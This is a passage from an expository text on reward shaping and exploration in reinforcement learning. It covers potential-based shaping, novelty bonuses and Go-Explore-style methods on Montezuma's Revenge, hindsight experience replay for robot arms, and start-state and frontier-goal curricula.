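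Because Φ(s) raises the values of all actions in a state equally, it doesn't change how they compare. Suppose both agents try turning back at C on the three-point route, with Q₀ = 0 and η = 1. The shaped agent lowers that action's value from 0 to −2 and still values the untried move to the goal at 0. The other agent lowers it from 2 to 0 and still values the untried move at 2. Both agents therefore value the move to the goal 2 higher than turning back, so ε-greedy or Boltzmann selection gives them the same action probabilities.

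In tabular Q-learning, a designer can achieve anything potential-based shaping does by changing the table's initial values. A poor potential therefore carries the same risk as pessimistic initial values.

A constant added to the potential is enough to change the search. Take the bicycle again, with γ = 0.99 and 0.028 metres per step, and suppose that it is now 900 metres from the goal. The designer might define its potential as the distance gained, 100, or as minus the distance remaining, −900. These potentials differ by 1,000 everywhere along the route and rank all positions identically. The shaping rewards for one step are:

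| Potential | Step towards the goal | Step away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Distance gained | −0.97 | −1.03 |
| Minus distance remaining | 9.03 | 8.97 |

In each row, the values for the two directions differ by about 0.06 but have the same sign. When the agent's value estimates start at zero, the first potential acts like optimistic initial values, so the agent moves on from even a good action after one try. The second acts like pessimistic initial values, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it tries first, which may well be riding away.

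Müller and Kudenko derive the condition for avoiding both problems. If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's value only when its shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. Good moves should therefore receive more than this amount and bad moves less. A designer can meet the condition more easily by adding a suitable constant to the potential of every non-terminal state.

Their first experiment trained a Q-learning agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid using the best possible potential, the true value of each square under the optimal policy. With this potential, an optimal move earns a shaped reward of exactly zero and any other move earns less, so the agent should be able to identify a good move after trying it once. It learned quickly when its initial estimates were zero, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they were −1 or 1.

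A second experiment used a potential that depended on the distance to the goal, and used three initial values for the agent. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the initial values. When every step gave a reward of -1, runs with the matching constant either succeeded very quickly or failed completely.

The failures came from the 250-step time limit. With initial values of zero, the matching constant lowered the potential of every ordinary state by 20 but left the final state at zero. It therefore added 20 to the reward for the last step of an episode, wherever the agent was. Some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. In theory, random actions would eventually have led them to the goal often enough to correct this, but not within the training budget.

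### What the designer has to know

The best potential is the value function of the optimal policy, but a designer who already knew that function would not need to train an agent. According to Parr's lecture, a terrible potential slows learning and wastes exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy does not change. Müller and Kudenko's results suggest that this guarantee helps little in practice, since an agent with limited training may never find that policy.

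However, a partial understanding of the task can be enough. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley by first rolling back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Distance to the goal would therefore be a misleading potential. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed instead, which is also imperfect because the car has to slow down each time it changes direction. With a suitable constant, their DQN agents still learned to solve the task reliably, but with other constants they did not.

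Laud's experiments with a simulated two-legged walker show how much a wrong guess can hurt learning when the shaping reward has no guarantee. The basic reward was already dense because it depended on the length of each step. With it alone, the walker covered 6 metres early in training and about 12 metres by the end of 10,000 episodes. Laud then added hand-written rewards based on different assumptions about how large the steps should be. The walker covered 12.5 metres with the reward that assumed large steps, 7 metres with the one for medium steps, and only 3 metres with the one for small steps, which was less than it had covered early in training without shaping.

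Laud's alternative was to let the agent estimate the right settings from its own first 500 episodes and only then add the shaping reward. The walker then reached between 11.5 and 13 metres, including when it started from the assumptions that had worked worst. In a more detailed simulation with about thirty times as many states, an agent trained this way had overtaken the best unshaped result after 2,000 episodes. It finished above 10 metres, while the unshaped agent stayed below 8. (Language models can now write and revise shaping rewards, which changes who makes the guess.)

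### Progress rewards in current use

Designers still write progress rewards by hand, often without the exact form the theorem requires. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to align crystals for X-ray experiments, which usually takes an experienced person. The agent sees the pattern of spots the crystal produces and chooses two angles by which to rotate the crystal. It succeeds when an axis of symmetry comes within five degrees of the X-ray beam.

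If dₜ is the angle to the nearest target after step t, the reward is

Rₜ = 100(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) / (d₀√t)

plus 100 for reaching the target within 50 steps. Unlike the first bicycle reward, this one charges for retreat. It is not potential-based, though, because the factor √t makes the same rotation worth less later in the episode, so an agent can gain by approaching first and retreating afterwards. Starting 40 degrees away, an agent that moved 10 degrees forward and 10 degrees back would earn 25 and then lose 17.7. But the profit shrinks with each repetition and adds up to only about 13 over 50 steps, before discounting. Reaching the target earns more than 100, so the loop is no temptation.

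Oppliger and colleagues report faster learning with this reward. In simulation, their agents quickly learned to succeed 100 percent of the time with three types of crystal. On real crystals, the agents needed only one or two more rotations on average than in simulation. Oppliger and colleagues had an advantage over the designers of the bicycle reward, because the simulator gives the exact angle to the target and a rotation that reduces that angle is nearly always a good one.

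More recently, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used this approach for bicycle control. They trained a controller with PPO in a detailed simulation and designed it for transfer to a real bicycle. Their reward combines separate terms for balance, speed and steering, so a designer must still judge how much each should count.

Martin's study suggests that Randløv and Alstrøm might have avoided the progress reward with a different kind of policy. Martin considered policies that calculate the steering force and the shift of weight as weighted sums of the observations, with coefficients drawn at random. Between 0.3 and 0.55 percent of these policies consistently reached the goal, depending on whether the observations included the acceleration of the lean. At those rates, trying one random policy per episode would find a successful one after about 180 to 330 episodes on average, with no reward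 for progress. More than half of the successful policies took a route within 1 percent of the shortest reported.

An agent that draws a new random action every hundredth of a second has practically no chance of riding a kilometre. An agent with randomly chosen weights responds to the same lean in the same way throughout the episode, and some such agents happen to keep the bicycle upright. How sparse the goal reward is therefore depends on what the agent varies at random and where the designer places the reward.

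## Montezuma's Revenge and bonuses for novelty

Robert Jaeger designed Montezuma's Revenge, and Parker Brothers published it in 1984. The player steers an explorer, Panama Joe, through a maze of underground rooms full of traps. In the Atari 2600 version that researchers use, an agent sees the screen, picks one of 18 joystick actions and receives any increase in the score as its reward. Points are so rare that many agents never earned any.

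A progress reward like the one for the bicycle would be hard to write because the route to the first key first leads away from it. Most researchers have therefore kept the game's score unchanged as a reward and added an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar surroundings.

### The route to the first key

Joe starts on a platform at the top of the first room, and the key hangs near the left wall. To get it, he has to:

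- climb down the middle ladder;
- jump to a rope and from there to a ledge on the right;
- climb down the right-hand ladder;
- run left along the floor and jump over a rolling skull;
- climb the left-hand ladder and jump to the key.

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent loses a life if it falls too far or hits the skull. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, put the route at about 70 decisions. The agent earns nothing for using the ladders and the rope. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses this room as a test, lists its only two rewards as 100 points for the key and 300 for opening a door.

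DeepMind's 2015 deep Q-network (DQN) played many Atari games at a human level but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Many different action sequences reach the key, so an agent acting at random is far more likely to find it than to produce one particular sequence of 70 actions, which has a chance of about 1 in 10⁸⁸ with 18 actions to choose from. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. DQN trained for 50 million steps (200 million frames, at four frames per action), enough for a random agent to pick up the key roughly a hundred times.

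DQN, however, cut its share of random actions to 10 percent early in training. The rest of the time it took the actions rated highest by a network that had been trained on almost no reward. It also learned slowly from any key it found. Its memory held the last million steps, and it replayed 32 of them after every fourth action. Each step was therefore replayed about eight times before being discarded. Each replay passes value back one step, so if DQN had used a table instead of a network, a single key would have affected only about eight of the 70 decisions that led to it.

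Burda and colleagues note that later learning algorithms reliably reached about 2,500 points without any special exploration method. DQN therefore scored zero because it failed both to find rewards often enough and to learn reliably from the ones it found.

### Counting screens that never repeat

A count-based bonus is typically proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the state. In Montezuma's Revenge, nearly every screen differs from all earlier ones by at least a few pixels, so almost every count is zero. Exact counts therefore cannot distinguish a new room from a slightly different view of the old one.

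Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate that similar screens share. They trained a model that assigns a probability to each screen, given the screens the agent has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability of the same screen immediately afterwards. The pseudo-count is

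N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A familiar screen hardly changes the model, so ρ′ − ρ is small and the pseudo-count is large.

Suppose the model records frequencies, and 4 of the first 100 screens were identical. Then ρ = 4/100 = 0.04 and ρ′ = 5/101 ≈ 0.0495. The formula gives 0.04 × 0.9505 / 0.0095 = 4, the true count. Now suppose a better model is given a screen that has never appeared before, with Joe on a familiar ladder but the skull in a new place. It might assign a probability of 0.02 before learning from the screen and 0.0297 afterwards. The pseudo-count is then 2, although the true count is zero.

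The agent's bonus was

0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01)

which comes to 0.5 for a pseudo-count of 0, 0.035 for 2, 0.025 for 4 and 0.005 for 100. DQN treats every positive game reward as 1, so on that scale a completely unfamiliar screen is worth half a key.

Bellemare and colleagues checked the pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were much smaller than these numbers, but the starting position correctly had the higher one.

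In Montezuma's Revenge, their agent learned to travel consistently through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames. By 100 million frames, one run was regularly scoring 6,600 points, though Burda and colleagues report a lower average of 3,700 for the method.

Unlike DQN, the agent not only received a bonus but also mixed the return from the rest of the episode into its learning targets. This let a reward immediately affect decisions made much earlier, and it helped even without the bonus. A form of optimistic initialisation did about as well as plain DQN on this game, perhaps because updates to a network can erase the optimistic starting values.

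### Prediction error as a sign of novelty

Burda and colleagues dropped the probability model and used a method called random network distillation, or RND. Two neural networks receive the same screen x. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns the screen into a list of numbers, f(x). The predictor network trains on the agent's past screens to produce the same numbers, f̂(x). The bonus is the squared difference between the two lists:

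bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target network's outputs are arbitrary, but the error in predicting them is useful because a neural network usually predicts better on inputs that resemble its training data. A large error therefore suggests that the agent has seen few similar screens. Burda and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, along with a varying number of examples of another digit, and measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples increased. A predictor that copied the target perfectly on all inputs would make the bonus useless, but ordinary training did not produce one.

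Prediction error can have causes other than novelty, and some of them never go away. Earlier curiosity bonuses rewarded the agent for failing to predict the next screen from the current screen and its own action. Suppose a television shows 200 pixels, each 0 or 1 at random. The best guess is 0.5 for every pixel, and the distance between the guess and the picture is always √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. An agent that maximises this error has a reason to keep watching forever. This is known as the noisy-television problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) fills half of a test grid with such pixels. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

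*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) placed a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the maze's reward consistently.

Montezuma's Revenge can produce the same behaviour without a television. Burda and colleagues used sticky actions, a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one. An agent with a next-screen bonus learned to move back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it could not predict whether one more step would take it across. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without any bonus and 8,152 for PPO with RND. The human reference score was 4,753.

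RND avoids this trap because the current screen fully determines the target network's output. The predictor soon learns to match that output for both rooms, so the error falls whichever one Joe ends up in. An endless series of new pictures would still attract the agent, because the predictor would not have trained on the next one.

Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. Pure noise yields no reward in the long run, because the agent's predictions of it stop improving. Burda and colleagues considered such methods too computationally demanding to run at scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports a version that makes progress on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, whereas RND needed 50 million.

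The 8,152 points also depended on how Burda and colleagues combined the bonus with the score. Their agent's expected bonus includes future games, since a new discovery in the next game is worth as much as one in the current game. If the expected bonus covered only the current game, the agent would become too cautious to try risky jumps. The expected score covers only the current game, because otherwise the agent could take an easy early reward, lose its lives on purpose and start again. The agent therefore keeps separate value estimates for the bonus and the score.

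With no game reward, RND agents consistently found more than half of the level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. With both the game reward and the novelty bonus, and about 2 billion frames, the best agent often found 22. It seldom finished the level, because the game's rewards discourage the necessary strategy. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but only once, and the final room lies behind two doors. The agent has to save two keys for them and pass up 300 points each time it walks past an earlier door. The novelty bonus for trying this was too small to make up for the lost points, so the agents did it only occasionally.

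### When the bonus distorts the task

An agent that maximises score plus bonus may not maximise the score. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such moments stayed novel because the agent rarely survived long enough to see many of them. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns more generally that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best one.

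*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested whether progress on Montezuma's Revenge carried over to other Atari games. The study added several bonuses to the same learner, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The 2016 pseudo-counts reached about 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. Newer bonuses, including RND, did not do significantly better there or across seven hard-to-explore games. On easier games, bonuses sometimes lowered the score and could do worse than ε-greedy exploration.

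The results from Ali Taïga and colleagues are strong evidence against ranking bonuses by their published scores on one game, because those scores came from different learners with different amounts of training. They are weaker evidence against RND as a complete method because, as Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledge, they tested its bonus without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had used with it.

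Giving the bonus a potential-based form can address the distortion problem, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The original theorem covers potentials that depend only on the state, whereas a novelty bonus also depends on what the agent has seen before. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) and its successor, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), extend the theorem to potentials that depend on other variables and show how to convert any bonus to this form. In the simplest conversion, the agent receives its bonuses as usual, and they are subtracted at the end of the episode with an adjustment for discounting, so that their discounted total is zero for every policy. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 received 100 steps before the end leads to a deduction of 1.37 on the last step.

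*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) proposes using the prediction error as the potential. If the error is 7.07 in front of the noisy television and zero elsewhere, with γ = 0.99, turning to the television gives a reward of 0.99 × 7.07, or about 7. Each further step of watching gives −0.07, and turning away gives −7.07. The agent may still look once, but it gets no further bonus for continuing to watch.

The guarantee weakens the incentive to explore. If every policy earns the same total bonus, an agent that correctly predicted the later deductions would expect no extra bonus from exploring. The converted bonus can therefore guide the agent only while its value estimates are still wrong.

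### Novelty within an episode and across training

A different reply is to train one policy to explore and another to score. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, did this with a bonus that never fades completely. They were concerned that once an ordinary bonus has faded in a room, the agent has no reason to go back there, even if the room leads somewhere it has not explored. Their bonus is

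bonus = (1/√n) × min(max(α, 1), 5)

Here n is an estimate of how often the agent has been in similar states during the current episode. It resets at the start of each episode, so even a room the agent has visited a thousand times in earlier episodes earns a bonus again. The factor α measures novelty over all of training and is calculated from the RND error. It is 1 for a screen with average error and 3 for a screen whose error is two standard deviations above average. A state with n = 4 therefore earns 0.5 if α is 1 and 1.5 if α is 3.

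To decide which states are similar, the agent uses features from a network that predicts the action taken between two consecutive screens. Changes unrelated to the agent's actions do not help with this prediction, so training does little to make the network represent them. Badia and colleagues tested the idea in mazes whose walls changed colour at random on every step. An agent with these features learned to explore each maze systematically. An RND agent did not, because it could see new colours by moving back and forth between two squares. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* points out that the features do not solve the problem when the agent's own actions cause the random changes, as when it holds the television's remote control.

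Never Give Up trains 32 policies in one network. Each gives the bonus a different weight, from 0 to 0.3, and the reported score comes from the policy with weight 0. The table shows average scores after 35 billion frames, which is about 18 years of play at 60 frames per second. All five agents use closely related versions of the same base learner:

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pong |
|---|---|---|
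| No bonus | 2,300 | 20.9 |
| RND bonus | 10,400 | 20.7 |
| Within-episode bonus, one policy | 3,000 | −8.1 |
| Combined bonus, one policy | 8,700 | −9.4 |
| Combined bonus, 32 policies | 10,400 | 19.6 |

The Pong results show that a permanent bonus can badly distort a task and that a separate scoring policy largely corrects this. On Montezuma's Revenge, however, the full method did no better than RND with the same learner. It did better on other games, such as Pitfall!, where it averaged 8,400 points and RND scored about zero. Badia and colleagues chose several of the method's settings by testing them on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, so its scores on those two games are not independent evidence of how well it generalises.

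In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy with the largest bonus weight scored 16,800, while the one with no bonus scored 10,400. Scoring above about 16,000 requires reaching the second level, which means giving up immediate rewards. The policy with the largest bonus weight sometimes reached that level, but the one with no bonus had not learned to do the same.

In one test, Badia and colleagues improved results further by replacing the learned features with Joe's position, the room, the level and the number of keys, all read directly from the game's memory. A single-policy agent then averaged close to 15,000 points and 25 rooms per episode. They also let the visit count n carry over for three episodes at a time, so that repeating the last episode's choices earned a smaller bonus. The agent then used its keys on different doors in each of the three episodes, averaging 14,660 points in the first and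 34,040 in the third. With learned features, it did not vary how it used the keys, probably because those features represented the number of keys only weakly.

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) made two main changes to Never Give Up. First, it uses separate networks to estimate future score and future bonus, which keeps learning stable when the two differ greatly in size. Second, a selection rule tracks which of the 32 policies has recently scored best and uses it more often, so the agent can explore heavily in one game and hardly at all in another. Agent57 was the first agent to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. Because it adjusts its exploration to each game, it answers part of the objection raised by Ali Taïga and colleagues, but it uses an enormous amount of experience.

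### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019 and published in *Nature* in 2021, explores without a bonus. *First return, then explore* (2020) identifies two weaknesses of bonus-driven agents, detachment and derailment. In detachment, an agent may explore part of one corridor, move on to another, and never go back because it has already used up the bonus near the first corridor's entrance. In derailment, random exploratory actions stop the agent from getting back to a distant place.

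Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached, together with the best route to each. It treats similar states as one place, or cell. As *Go-Explore* (2019) describes it, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to that cell without any random actions.
3. Explore from there at random.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, along with any better routes to old ones.

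In the version that produced the best-known scores, the second step resets the simulator to a saved state, which a real robot could not do. The resulting routes are also fragile, because they are fixed lists of actions that worked in a game without sticky actions. A second phase therefore trains a policy to achieve the same results when the game does not respond exactly as before.

The choice of cells matters as much as the resets. Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points with the simplest cells, which are small, coarse copies of the screen. In 2019, it averaged more than 650,000 points with cells based on hand-chosen features. *TopoExplore* (2026) lists these features as the level, the room, the keys held and Joe's approximate position, all taken from the game's memory. The game's scoring was the same in both cases, but the designer's choice of features specified which differences between states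 were worth exploring.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, kept the resets without needing hand-designed cells or a predictable game. Their method, GowU, runs many copies of the game at once. Each copy usually repeats one random action for 3 to 20 steps, much as in the work of Dabney and colleagues. When Joe dies in one copy, the program resets it to the state of the surviving copy in its group with the highest score, using the RND error to break ties. When Joe dies in all the copies, the program returns them to earlier states.

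After 400 million frames, the routes GowU had found averaged 98,249 points. The search failed without the RND error to break ties. PPO learned from the routes by starting near the end of each one and moving the starting point earlier as the policy improved. The trained policies averaged 196,312 points, and the best of ten runs averaged 263,111. These are the highest scores so far without hand-chosen state features. Training the policies took far more frames than finding the routes.

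The search also had to avoid a bug in the game that let the agent collect the reward for a key again and again. Mhammedi and Cohan blocked it by treating the exploit as a death. Like the bicycle's first progress reward, the original score rewarded the agent for repeating a loop, though finding this loop took a thorough search.

### Learning without resets in 2026

Agents that cannot reset the game still score far less. In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado compared several of them after 200 million frames, less than one percent of the number Never Give Up had used. Their own agent, Wayfarer, had a median score of 5,108 on Montezuma's Revenge, slightly above the human reference. DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and trains on imagined experience, had a median of 2,524. DQN and two of its successors, including Rainbow, still scored zero.

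Wayfarer explores by learning skills instead of adding a bonus to the score. It first learns five features of the screen that change slowly as the agent moves around, and which therefore tend to differ between places that are hard to travel between. For each feature u, it trains one skill to increase the feature and another to decrease it. The reward for the first skill over n steps is

u(xₜ₊ₙ) − u(xₜ)

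The second skill gets the same amount with the opposite sign. Going back and forth earns nothing, since the gains and losses cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. Wayfarer also trains the underlying network to predict the agent's actions, as Never Give Up does, to keep the features from tracking timers or other things the agent can't control.

The agent can choose any of the ten skills instead of a single joystick action. A few skills in a row can take Joe to the first key. This shortens the chain of 70 decisions, making the key easier both to find and to learn from. Lintunen and Machado found that the agent favoured skills soon after entering a new room and returned to single actions as the room became familiar.

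Some skills also worked in places the agent had never seen. Lintunen and Machado took two skills from an early stage of training, when the agent knew only the first room, and tried them in other rooms without further learning. One still moved the agent right and down ladders, the other still moved it left along ropes, and both avoided skulls. These were selected examples, so they do not show how often skills transfer.

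Learning skills also helped in other games, though not in all of them. Across ten difficult Atari games, it raised the median human-normalised score after 100 million frames to 2.5 times that of the same agent without skills. On Pitfall!, Wayfarer learned to cross deadly pools and climb out of holes, but it never achieved a positive score.

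## A robot arm paid only for success

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper on three tasks:

- pushing a box across a table to a target, with the fingers locked;
- sliding a puck so that it stops at a target beyond the arm's reach;
- picking up a box and holding it at a target in the air.

At every step, the reward was 0 if the object lay within a fixed distance of its target and −1 otherwise. An episode counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm in the sliding task. Because the experimenters discarded starting positions that already met the goal, an arm that never touched the object received −1 at every step.

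This reward has the same form as the step penalty in the corridor, but it guides the agent much less. The arm's positions and movements are continuous, so the agent can never try every action in every state.

### Learning from a missed target

Suppose a hockey player misses the net to the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. Hindsight experience replay, or HER, lets an agent learn from its failures in this way. It uses a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the desired goal as an input along with the state. The algorithm repeats five steps:

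1. Choose a goal and play an episode, trying to reach it.
2. Store each step with that goal and the reward it earned.
3. Choose another goal that the episode did reach, such as the object's final position.
4. Store each step again with the new goal and the reward it would have earned under that goal.
5. Train on a random sample of the stored steps.

The second copy is valid because the goal influences which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. The learning method has to be off-policy, like Q-learning or DQN, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. The designer also needs a way to compute the reward for any goal and to find a goal that a given state satisfies.

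Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the method with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has n steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It receives −1 at every step until the rows match. In the four-bit episode below, the agent starts at 0000, aims for 1101 and ends at 1001:

| Action | New row | Reward for goal 1101 | Reward for goal 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|
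| Flip bit 3 | 0010 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 1 | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 3 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 4 | 1001 | −1 | 0 |

The rewards for the original goal are all the same, so they don't distinguish a good flip from a bad one. From the rewards for the substitute goal, the network can learn that flipping bit 4 turns 1000 into 1001. With enough such examples, it can learn to flip whichever bits differ from the goal, and so reach goals it has never reached.

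An untrained agent visits at most n new rows in n steps, and there are 2ⁿ possible targets, so its chance of success is at most n/2ⁿ. That is one in 630 for 13 bits and one in 27 billion for 40 bits. In the experiment, DQN solved the task only up to 13 bits, while DQN with HER solved it up to 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that a novelty bonus would not help with long rows, because the agent already visits many different states and there are too many to search.

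*Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) extends the idea to policy-gradient methods and tests it on a similar task with one extra step. With 8 bits, where a random agent can succeed in up to 3.5 percent of episodes, policy gradients without hindsight learned excellent policies. A version with hindsight and a learned baseline did so more than 400 batches sooner, but its policies got worse with further training. With 16 bits, where a random agent can succeed in at most about 0.03 percent of episodes, hindsight made learning stable and efficient.

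### Results on the arm

For the arm, Andrychowicz and colleagues used DDPG, an off-policy method for continuous actions. It trains one network to estimate action values and another to choose high-value actions. DDPG alone failed on all three tasks. A count-based bonus, tuned over 44 combinations of settings, helped it make some progress on sliding but not on the other two. DDPG with HER solved all three almost perfectly.

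The choice of substitute goals mattered most for sliding. The best method chose four or eight random positions that the object reached later in the same episode, and it was the only one that solved sliding almost perfectly. Using more than eight worsened results because too few stored steps still had their original goals.

HER depends on the agent moving the object by accident. If the gripper never touches the box, the box ends where it started, so the substitute goal is met from the first step and the agent learns nothing about moving boxes. Once the arm starts knocking the box around, the substitute goals spread out. They become harder as the arm improves, so the agent gets a curriculum without anyone designing one.

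The arm was too unlikely to lift the box by accident, so Andrychowicz and colleagues at first could not train it to do pick-and-place. They then recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box and started half the training episodes there. The published pick-and-place result therefore does not come from an agent trained entirely from scratch. They later found that they didn't need the recorded state if some targets were on the table and others in the air.

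Varied targets also helped on the other tasks. When every episode had the same target, HER still did much better than plain DDPG, but it learned more slowly than with varied targets. The paper therefore recommends training on many goals even when only one matters.

The pick-and-place policy also ran on a physical robot without further training and succeeded in two of five trials. After it was retrained in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

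### Why the distance reward failed

The experimenters also replaced the binary reward with one based on distance. If d is the object's distance from the target before an action and d′ the distance afterwards, the reward was

r = λdᵖ − d′ᵖ

With λ = 1, this reward is positive when the object moves closer to the goal and negative when it moves away. With λ = 0, it is a penalty that grows with the remaining distance. The version with λ = 0 and p = 2 performed best, but neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any task with any version. Rescaling the distances and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object did not help either.

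Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the agent was maximising something quite different from success at the end of the episode. Second, the shaped reward penalised clumsy attempts, and some agents learned not to touch the box at all. Suppose the box is 20 cm from the target and an untrained arm knocks it 5 cm in a random direction. The squared distance rises from 400 to 425 on average, so the arm does better by leaving the box alone. The binary reward is −1 in both cases, so it does not discourage the attempt.

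This is good evidence against simple distance rewards for handling objects, but weaker evidence against shaping in general. The guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply, because the distance reward replaced the task reward instead of adding to it. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked for a test of HER with shaping on a task where shaping alone was known to work. Bit-flipping is such a task, since every correct flip brings the row closer to its target. Successful shaped rewards for harder manipulation were more elaborate. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite one with five carefully weighted terms for stacking one brick on another.

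### Starting close to success

The recorded grasp is a simple example of a start-state curriculum, in which the designer begins episodes close to success and moves the start back as the agent improves. On the stepping stones, an agent that starts on the last stone finds the gem in one episode out of five. Once it has learned that choice, it can start one stone earlier and again has only one new choice to discover. Discovering all ten choices this way takes about 50 episodes, plus practice, compared with 9.8 million when every episode starts on the first stone.

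The designer has to know which states lie close to success. *FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) takes them from a demonstration. The agent receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and starts near the end of the demonstration. When it has succeeded in the last ten episodes from one point, the start moves four steps back. After the agent has worked back to the beginning of the demonstration, a second curriculum introduces other starting positions. It favours positions from which the agent sometimes succeeds over those from which it always fails or those it has already mastered.

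Choi and colleagues tested this on 14 simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, inserting a peg, and carrying a box with a humanoid robot. With one demonstration per task, the average success rate approached 100 percent within an hour on a single graphics card. The three other methods they tested also used demonstrations, but none achieved this.

Performance fell only slightly when the experimenters removed the demonstrator's actions and kept just the sequence of states. The demonstration therefore helped mainly by providing useful starting points. Someone still had to solve each task once, so these agents were not trained from scratch.

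Moving to new starting positions became harder with only 16 copies of the simulator running in parallel. An agent that drew starting positions uniformly failed completely at stacking cubes, while one that favoured positions similar to those in the demonstration learned the task. The choice between these sampling methods mattered less with 1,024 copies.

PPO failed completely in this set-up, and Choi and colleagues conclude that their approach works best with off-policy methods. That may not be true of all backward curricula, since Mhammedi and Cohan succeeded in training PPO from the ends of routes in Montezuma's Revenge. Both approaches, like the best-known version of Go-Explore, rely on resetting a simulator to chosen states.

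### Choosing goals at the frontier

HER changes what the agent learns from an episode, but it does not choose where the agent should go next. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026) describes an agent, SIERL, that makes this choice without resetting the environment. In each episode, SIERL first heads for a sub-goal at the edge of the region it knows, then continues towards the main goal.

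To find the edge, SIERL counts its visits to each state. A state with N visits has a familiarity of N/(N + 1), and the familiarity of a path is the product of its states' familiarities. If a path has ten states with 9 visits each, its familiarity is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With 99 visits each, it is about 0.90. A distant state therefore becomes familiar only after the agent has travelled the whole path many times.

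SIERL excludes states above a familiarity threshold when choosing a sub-goal. Among the rest, it favours those the agent has had some practice reaching and that have a low estimated cost for the whole route, from the start to the sub-goal and on to the main goal. If the agent reaches a new state on the way to the sub-goal, it may switch to the main goal immediately.

The tests used small grid worlds with a reward of −1 per step and 0 at the goal. In hallways lined with one-way tiles, reaching the end required an exact sequence of moves. SIERL learned to reach the main goal in all ten runs of each hallway, doing better than HER and about as well as a novelty bonus. In a larger world of four connected rooms, it did about as well as HER and worse than the novelty bonus.

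SIERL's advantage was clearest when Sotirchos and colleagues asked the trained agents to go to random locations. It clearly beat every other method in the four rooms and in a world with a large trap-shaped wall. Choosing sub-goals at random from the frontier made SIERL noticeably worse at reaching the main goal in the four rooms, so the cost estimates were useful. The method relies on visit counts, which limits it to discrete states and actions, and its familiarity threshold has to suit the size of the environment.

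### Exploration with a single distant goal

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave their agent a single goal state, such as a peg already in its hole, which it tried to reach in every training episode. They used no rewards or easier goals.

The agent learned by contrastive reinforcement learning. It takes a state s and an action a from a past episode, and trains two networks, φ and ψ, to pick out a state that came later in the same episode from a group of states drawn from elsewhere. The score for a candidate state g is φ(s, a)·ψ(g), and training increases

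log [exp(score of the true later state) / sum of exp(score) over all candidates]

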